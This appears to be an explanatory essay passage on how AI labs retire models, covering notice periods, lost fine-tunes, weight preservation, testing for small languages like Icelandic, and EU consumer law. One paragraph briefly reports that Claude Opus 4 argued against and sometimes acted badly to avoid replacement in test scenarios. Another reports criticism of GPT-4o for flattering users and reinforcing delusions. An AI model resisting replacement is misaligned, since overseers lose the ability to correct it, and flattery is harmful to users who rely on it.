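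Organizations that use the same language can also share test sets and grading. Four Icelandic offices that each wrote 400 items would have 1,600 in total, enough to detect the two-point drop that one office could not tell from chance. The Irish leaderboard launched by Údarás na Gaeltachta and its partners shows that a state agency and universities can maintain tests for a whole language community. The Bashkir and Yiddish projects have also built benchmarks that others can use.

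If the items in a shared test set are public, a lab may train on them, and scores will rise even if the model's Icelandic does not improve. The organizers should therefore keep some items private and replace them regularly. A shared set also cannot cover each office's forms and deadlines, so each office still needs some items of its own.

Those extra tests can be small. One practitioner quoted in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) said that evaluation "has to be proportional to what is at stake". With 50 items, a paired test needs at least six losses and no gains to reach significance, so it can detect only a drop of 12 percentage points or more. That is too coarse to judge style, but it would catch an assistant that had started answering Icelanders in English.

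## What labs promise about old models, and what they could promise

A deployer can compare two versions of a model only while both are running, so the time it has for testing depends on how much notice the provider gives before retiring the old one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish retirement dates and recommend replacements, but none of them promises in its policies that a replacement will do everything the old model did.

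### Notice periods in 2026

| Service | Notice before retirement | Later requests to the old model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized variants and image models, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
| Claude API | At least 60 days | Fail |
| Gemini API | From none to about 15 weeks in recent cases | Fail or go to a newer model |
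| Google Cloud | Google announces a date once the next stable version is out | Usually fail |

OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, which it will shut down on December 11, 2026. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, announcing on October 14 that all four would leave the API on January 14, 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's policy promises at least six months and that the company gave no reason for the shorter period. On October 30, a customer complained on OpenAI's forum about the short notice, and nobody had replied by mid-November.

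OpenAI can also rewrite the policy. In August 2026, its three-month minimum notice period applied only to specialized variants of its main models, such as those for coding. By November, it had added image-generation models to that category and removed a promise to give as much notice as reasonably possible when safety or compliance required a faster retirement. On November 10, it gave three months' notice that it would retire `gpt-image-2`.

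Anthropic now gives users less notice before it retires a model. Users of Claude 2 had 181 days in 2025, and users of Claude Opus 3 had 189. Every notice since December 2025 has given 60 to 62 days, according to Anthropic's published dates. The company also lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release, but some models stay available longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still active in late November 2026, although Anthropic could have retired it from October 15. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the versions of Claude they run, so their customers may have more or less time.

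### The end of customers' fine-tuned models

On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced it would shut down many models on October 23, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024. The list also included `gpt-4-0613`, the last available snapshot of the four used in the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat that study. In mid-October, a developer asked on OpenAI's forum for archived outputs and logs from an old GPT-3.5 snapshot.

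The list also included models that customers had fine-tuned on their own examples, perhaps to answer in the style of their support staff. OpenAI set the same October date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models. Customers still have their examples, but OpenAI keeps the resulting weights, which are useless without the base model.

In *Deprecation notice*, a thread about these shutdowns, one customer objected to losing models that many people had spent "disproportionate amounts of time" adjusting. Another planned to move to Mistral or open-weight models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again. Fine-tuned models had sometimes stayed available longer than their base models. According to one developer's list in the thread, fine-tuned versions of the June 2023 GPT-3.5 snapshot lasted two years longer than the snapshot. OpenAI's current rule is to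 shut down a fine-tuned model along with its base model.

Normally a customer could retrain on a newer base model, but OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. The service stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will stop all new training on January 6, 2027. Eight days later, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, along with the fine-tuned models built on them. Digital Matters notes that this leaves customers with no OpenAI model to retrain on. They can put their examples in a prompt or train another company's model. Either way, they have to test the result from the beginning.

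Recommended replacements may not last long either. In August, OpenAI was directing owners of fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano models to GPT-5.4 nano. On October 1, it announced that it would shut down GPT-5.4 nano the following April.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions. Digital Matters found that Luna costs less per token than any of them. But Luna reasons by default, which can slow its answers, raise the total cost and break tool calls in older software.

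Customers may not know that a shutdown date affects them, because many website plugins request `gpt-4o-mini` without a date in the name, and OpenAI's January notice lists only dated snapshots. Software can now look up a model's shutdown date through the API, which should help. But OpenAI also scheduled its testing service, Evals, to close on November 30, 2026, so deployers who kept their tests there had to move them during the same months.

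### Requests that Google sends to another model

In late 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* described a shut-down model as "completely turned off". Since then, Google has often sent requests for a retired model to its successor instead. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that it was sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. It had launched Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks earlier, with an introductory price due to run until December 31. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning of the switch.

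The same name could still refer to a different model elsewhere at Google. On November 16, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* listed Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.5 Flash among the models eligible for a new discount.

Google also changed course on Gemini 2.5. On September 18 it limited these models to existing users but said it would serve them "until further notice". On November 2 it gave 29 days' notice that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. Google warned that the new model handles some requests differently, so older software could still fail. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13 as its most capable model and will start sending its requests to Gemini 4 Carbon nine weeks later, on December 15.

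Automatic switching helps the many developers who miss retirement notices. With it, the app that called every dog a Golden Retriever after its model disappeared would probably have kept identifying breeds. But a deployer that gets an error can see that something has changed. After an automatic switch, a deployer that chose a fixed version may be running one it has never tested. The difference may be small, as it was when researchers moved a search-grading task from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. It could be larger for another task, and a deployer that doesn't know about the switch has no reason to check. Google could let customers choose in advance between an error and a substitute.

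Notice also helps little if the customer has no replacement to adopt. *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes a customer whose two Gemini 2.5 models were due to retire on June 17, 2026, while both successors were still previews. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* came from a customer whose family wellness app had to process its data in Canada. Google had told the customer that Gemini 2.5 Flash would move to "Extended Lifecycle Access" on October 20, but the recommended successors seemed to run only in the United States, the European Union or an unspecified location. Google Cloud began offering Gemini 3.8 Flash with processing in Canada on November 9, almost three weeks after that date.

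### Why preserved weights do not preserve access

In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of future models that its staff use heavily, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it about its development and use, and to record any preferences the model expresses about future models, but it did not promise to act on them.

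Anthropic gives several reasons for its promises. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers lose the chance to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes behaved badly when it had no other way to avoid replacement. Anthropic's most speculative reason is that retirement might matter morally to the models themselves. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more help for users who had come to value a specific model. Anthropic then published a support page for people changing models.

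Stored weights are only a file. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 2 bytes each, or 2,000 gigabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing them costs $40. To answer requests quickly, a provider has to hold all the weights in the fast memory of its AI chips. With 80 gigabytes per chip, that takes at least 25 chips. If each chip costs $2 an hour, the provider pays about $36,500 a month even if nobody sends a request.

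Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models, probably largely because each one needs its own set of chips. An old model with few users leaves its chips mostly idle, so they earn less than they would running a popular model. Engineers must also keep the old model's software working as they replace hardware. Anthropic's commitment doesn't mention preserving the serving software, the default settings or the system prompt, all of which can affect a model's answers.

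Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, so it should still have those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Miðeind had preferred for Icelandic. But Icelandic translators can't use the model.

Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it in the Claude app for all paying customers and on the API for people who apply, and it intends to approve applications liberally. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it chose this model because many users loved its character and researchers found it interesting. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter because the model had expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections. Anthropic has made no similar commitment for other models.

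The exception shows that a lab can keep serving a retired model if it wants to, but it was made for a model with many vocal admirers. A lab is unlikely to do the same for a model that a few hundred people need for Icelandic, even if they depend on it more.

Occasional access would cost much less than continuous service. In the example above, running the model for one day a month would cost $1,200. A telephone agent or chatbot could not run on that schedule, but researchers could repeat old tests and deployers could compare a replacement with the old model. Anthropic could also expand the report it already writes about each retired model to include a large archive of test prompts and replies in many languages.

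### Why no lab can promise that behavior will last

No lab could credibly promise that a new version will keep behaving like the old one, though deployers might prefer such a simple promise. The lab could never test it, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible requests of just ten tokens. Even with the same weights, a model does not always give the same answer to the same request.

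A promise to preserve a model's behavior would also prevent the lab from fixing its flaws. If OpenAI had promised to preserve GPT-4's March 2023 behavior, it would have broken that promise in June by making the model more resistant to a popular jailbreak.

An exception for safety doesn't solve the problem, because the lab would decide what counts as a safety fix and could describe almost any change in tone or caution that way. Even a genuine safety fix can damage other behavior.

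### What 300 tests can support

A lab can make a narrower promise about a named version, a kind of request and a maximum failure rate. If a model fails a share *p* of the time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of passing 300 tests. If a model passes all 300, the lab can therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. After *n* tests without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

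A service with 10,000 requests a month could still have 100 failures within the 1% limit. The result applies only to requests like those tested, so if the lab draws its 300 questions at random from Icelandic questions about benefits, it doesn't cover Icelandic letters. The tests must also be independent. Thirty questions in ten wordings each do not count as 300 independent tests.

If a lab made such a promise for 100 languages, each with 95% confidence, up to five of the limits could be wrong on average. For the lab to have 95% confidence in all 100 at once, the model would have to pass about 760 tests in each language without a failure. That is feasible for simple requirements that a program can check, such as replying in the user's language. It is much harder for good style, because people have to grade the answers and no model is likely to have a perfect record.

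The result also stops applying when the version or its settings change. To protect against bad updates, the lab would have to promise to repeat the test before every switch.

### Fixed versions and published losses

A provider could instead promise to serve the same weights with the same settings until a stated date, perhaps two years after release. A deployer that spends 200 hours testing each version would then do so every two years instead of every year. Anthropic already promises fixed weights for each snapshot, but a stronger promise would also fix the numerical precision, the way the server picks tokens and the default reasoning effort.

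Outsiders could check this by comparing a model's replies over time, and some methods cost only cents a year. But providers are removing some controls these methods use. The newest version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets the temperature, and Google Cloud has begun to ignore the setting on some new models. This rules out a recent method that uses a low temperature to reveal tiny changes in a model.

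To keep this promise, the provider must reserve chips for the old version and can't freely move it to cheaper hardware, which might change its answers. If someone found a dangerous flaw, the provider would have to break the promise by changing the model or its filters at once. The promise should therefore allow urgent safety changes but require the provider to date and describe each one.

An alias can't provide this kind of stability. OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias, for example, follows the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it will regularly update the snapshot behind the alias, and recommends other models for production use.

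A list of known losses would be a weaker promise but would take little extra work, because labs already compare new models with old ones. For each language and type of task, a lab could give the old score, the new score, the number of questions and the margin of error. Listing every lost answer would be impractical, because even a good update could lose thousands on a large test set.

Customers could check such a list against their own results, but it would include only losses that the lab had chosen to measure. A lab that never tests Icelandic, for example, can't report that an update made its model worse at Icelandic. The list should therefore name the languages that the lab did not test, so that readers don't assume those languages were unaffected. Labs also have a commercial reason to be vague. Even OpenAI, which had promised to explain its updates' known limitations, left them out of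 several later announcements.

### A limit on losses in each language

A lab could go further and promise that no update will lower the score in any listed language by more than a set margin, such as 3 percentage points, on a named test. To show this, it has to rule out a larger loss, which is harder than failing to find one. If an update makes no difference on average but changes the results on a share *d* of the questions, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of *M* is about

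*n* = *d* × (2.8/*M*)².

If *d* is 10% and *M* is 3%, the lab needs about 870 questions. If two people each spend two minutes grading every answer from both versions, the work takes 116 hours and costs about $3,500 at $30 an hour. Doing this for 30 languages would cost about $105,000, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. In some languages, finding qualified graders may be harder than paying them.

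If an update harmed none of 30 languages and each had an 80% chance of passing, about six would still fail by chance. A sensible rule would have the lab retest those languages with new questions before delaying a release. On average, only about one of the 30 would fail both tests by chance.

A lab could keep its promise with every update while the model loses 3 points each time, which would leave it 15 points worse after five updates. The lab should therefore compare each new version with the best earlier version as well as the previous one.

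If the lab writes and grades the test, customers have to trust its results. A language community could hold the questions instead, as the Irish leaderboard's organizers might do for Irish. The community could choose tasks that matter to speakers and judge the answers by its own standards. But testing a hosted model means sending it the questions, so the provider receives them the first time they are used. The provider would have to agree not to keep the questions or train on them.

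A community also needs access to the new version before the old one disappears, and some consequence if the new one fails. The most useful consequence would be a delay, so the lab could promise to keep the old version until its successor passes or another year goes by. The one-year limit would prevent a single failed test from forcing the lab to run an old model forever. The delay would give speakers time to find another model, and paying for the old model's chips in the meantime would give the lab a financial reason to repair the loss.

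The duty could backfire if it applied only to languages a lab claims to support, because the lab could claim fewer. The lab might also improve its scores on the tested tasks and neglect others. Both risks are smaller if the test covers several kinds of writing and the community keeps changing the questions.

### Paid access, escrow and release

Customers who can't switch in time might pay to keep an old model. OpenAI may offer them dedicated capacity, but it publishes neither a price nor conditions, so deployers can't rely on that option when they choose a model.

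Customers could share the price of keeping a model running, which could be high for one of them alone. If that price is $36,500 a month, as in the earlier example, 100 customers could each pay $365, plus the cost of their own use. A provider could set a minimum number of subscribers and keep the model running as long as that many paid. This would work poorly for a model that only a few small organizations need. A public language agency might pay on their behalf, but most of its money would go toward an aging model instead of better tests or training data.

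A lab could also place a model's weights in escrow with an independent organization, which may release them under agreed conditions, such as the lab's bankruptcy. Anthropic's promise gives no protection in that case because it lasts only for the lifetime of the company. The organization could verify the deposit by running the model and comparing its answers with the lab's. It would also need the serving software and money for chips to keep the model usable, and strong security to prevent theft of the weights.

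Releasing the weights publicly would give the strongest assurance, because nobody could withdraw the model afterwards and anyone could check that its behavior had stayed the same. In September 2026, users on OpenAI's forum were discussing a request to release the weights of Sora 2, a video model that the company was about to shut down without recommending a replacement.

Releasing an old model's weights has serious drawbacks for a lab. Competitors could study the model, and anyone could train away its safeguards. The lab could not withdraw the weights if people later found a dangerous use for them. These concerns are weaker for GPT-3.5 than for a model that was at the frontier a year ago, because anyone can already download models far more capable than GPT-3.5.

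Even when a model's weights are public, a company can stop hosting it. Google Cloud was due to stop hosting sixteen open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, on October 21, 2026, after three months' notice. Customers would have to find another host or run the models themselves, but they could keep using exactly the same model, which no customer of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet can do.

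### The case against holding labs to old behavior

Old models can be unsafe in ways their users may not notice. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that one critic, Terre, argued GPT-4o's training made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. Terre also saw the campaign to save the model as evidence of the problem, arguing that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. Many people wanted GPT-4o for ordinary work, so this argument goes too far if it is meant to explain every user's attachment. But it is a good reason not to decide whether to keep a model on popularity alone.

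Keeping an extra model available also takes staff time. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists customer support, evaluation and safety monitoring among the costs. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the lab has to test every version it still serves, including those whose original engineers have moved on. Chips that run old models can't run new ones at the same time, and the new ones may serve many more people, including speakers of the same small languages. For example, a rule meant to protect Kinyarwanda speakers would have harmed them if it had delayed Gemini 2.5 Pro.

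A strict rule against any loss would be especially harmful. It would have blocked the update from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, which did much better at Scottish Gaelic grammar but scored lower in translation. Training methods that preserve old answers often reduce what a model learns from new data, so users would get stability but slower improvement.

These objections are strong against preserving behavior indefinitely. They are much weaker against promises about notice, because six months of service costs a known amount and a lab can always make an exception for a dangerous model. They hardly apply to publishing test results. A lab may be right to make Gaelic translation worse to improve Gaelic grammar, but it should publish the results so that translators don't have to learn about the change from their customers.

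Labs could also object that customers can already switch to a competitor. That is a remedy for a company with several good models to choose from, but less of one for someone who has fine-tuned a model or written long prompts for it, or who works in a language that only one lab's models handle well.

### What European law requires

Since January 2022, Article 19 of EU Directive 2019/770 has limited how companies may change digital services that they supply to consumers over a period of time. A company may always make changes that keep the service in line with the contract. It may make other changes only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company explains the change clearly.

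If a change makes the service worse for consumers in more than a minor way, the company must also tell them reasonably far in advance, in a form they can keep, such as an email. They can then cancel without charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later, unless the company lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost.

A ChatGPT subscriber in Ireland could have argued that the sudden removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 broke these rules. But Article 19 would have let the subscriber cancel and recover money paid for the remaining period, not get GPT-4o back. OpenAI might also have relied on the exception, since it restored the model to paying customers within days.

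Losses in a small language could be hard to prove. According to the directive's recitals, harm must be judged objectively, by what is normal for services of the same type. If rival chatbots make just as many mistakes in Irish, a court might decide that the subscriber has lost nothing that such a service normally provides.

The directive protects people who act outside their trade or profession, so most deployers have to rely on their contracts. Member states may extend similar rights to small businesses and nonprofits. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act gives deployers some help by requiring providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models up-to-date information about their capabilities and limitations. It does not require providers to compare a new version with the previous one or to keep the previous one available for any period.

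A deployer that sells an app to consumers has its own duties under Article 19, even if its model provider caused the change. Suppose an Irish company sells a language course that uses Claude, and the replacement model explains grammar worse. The company may have to warn its subscribers and let them cancel. If Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring the old model, the company has that long to test the replacement, try to fix the prompt and tell its customers what they will lose.
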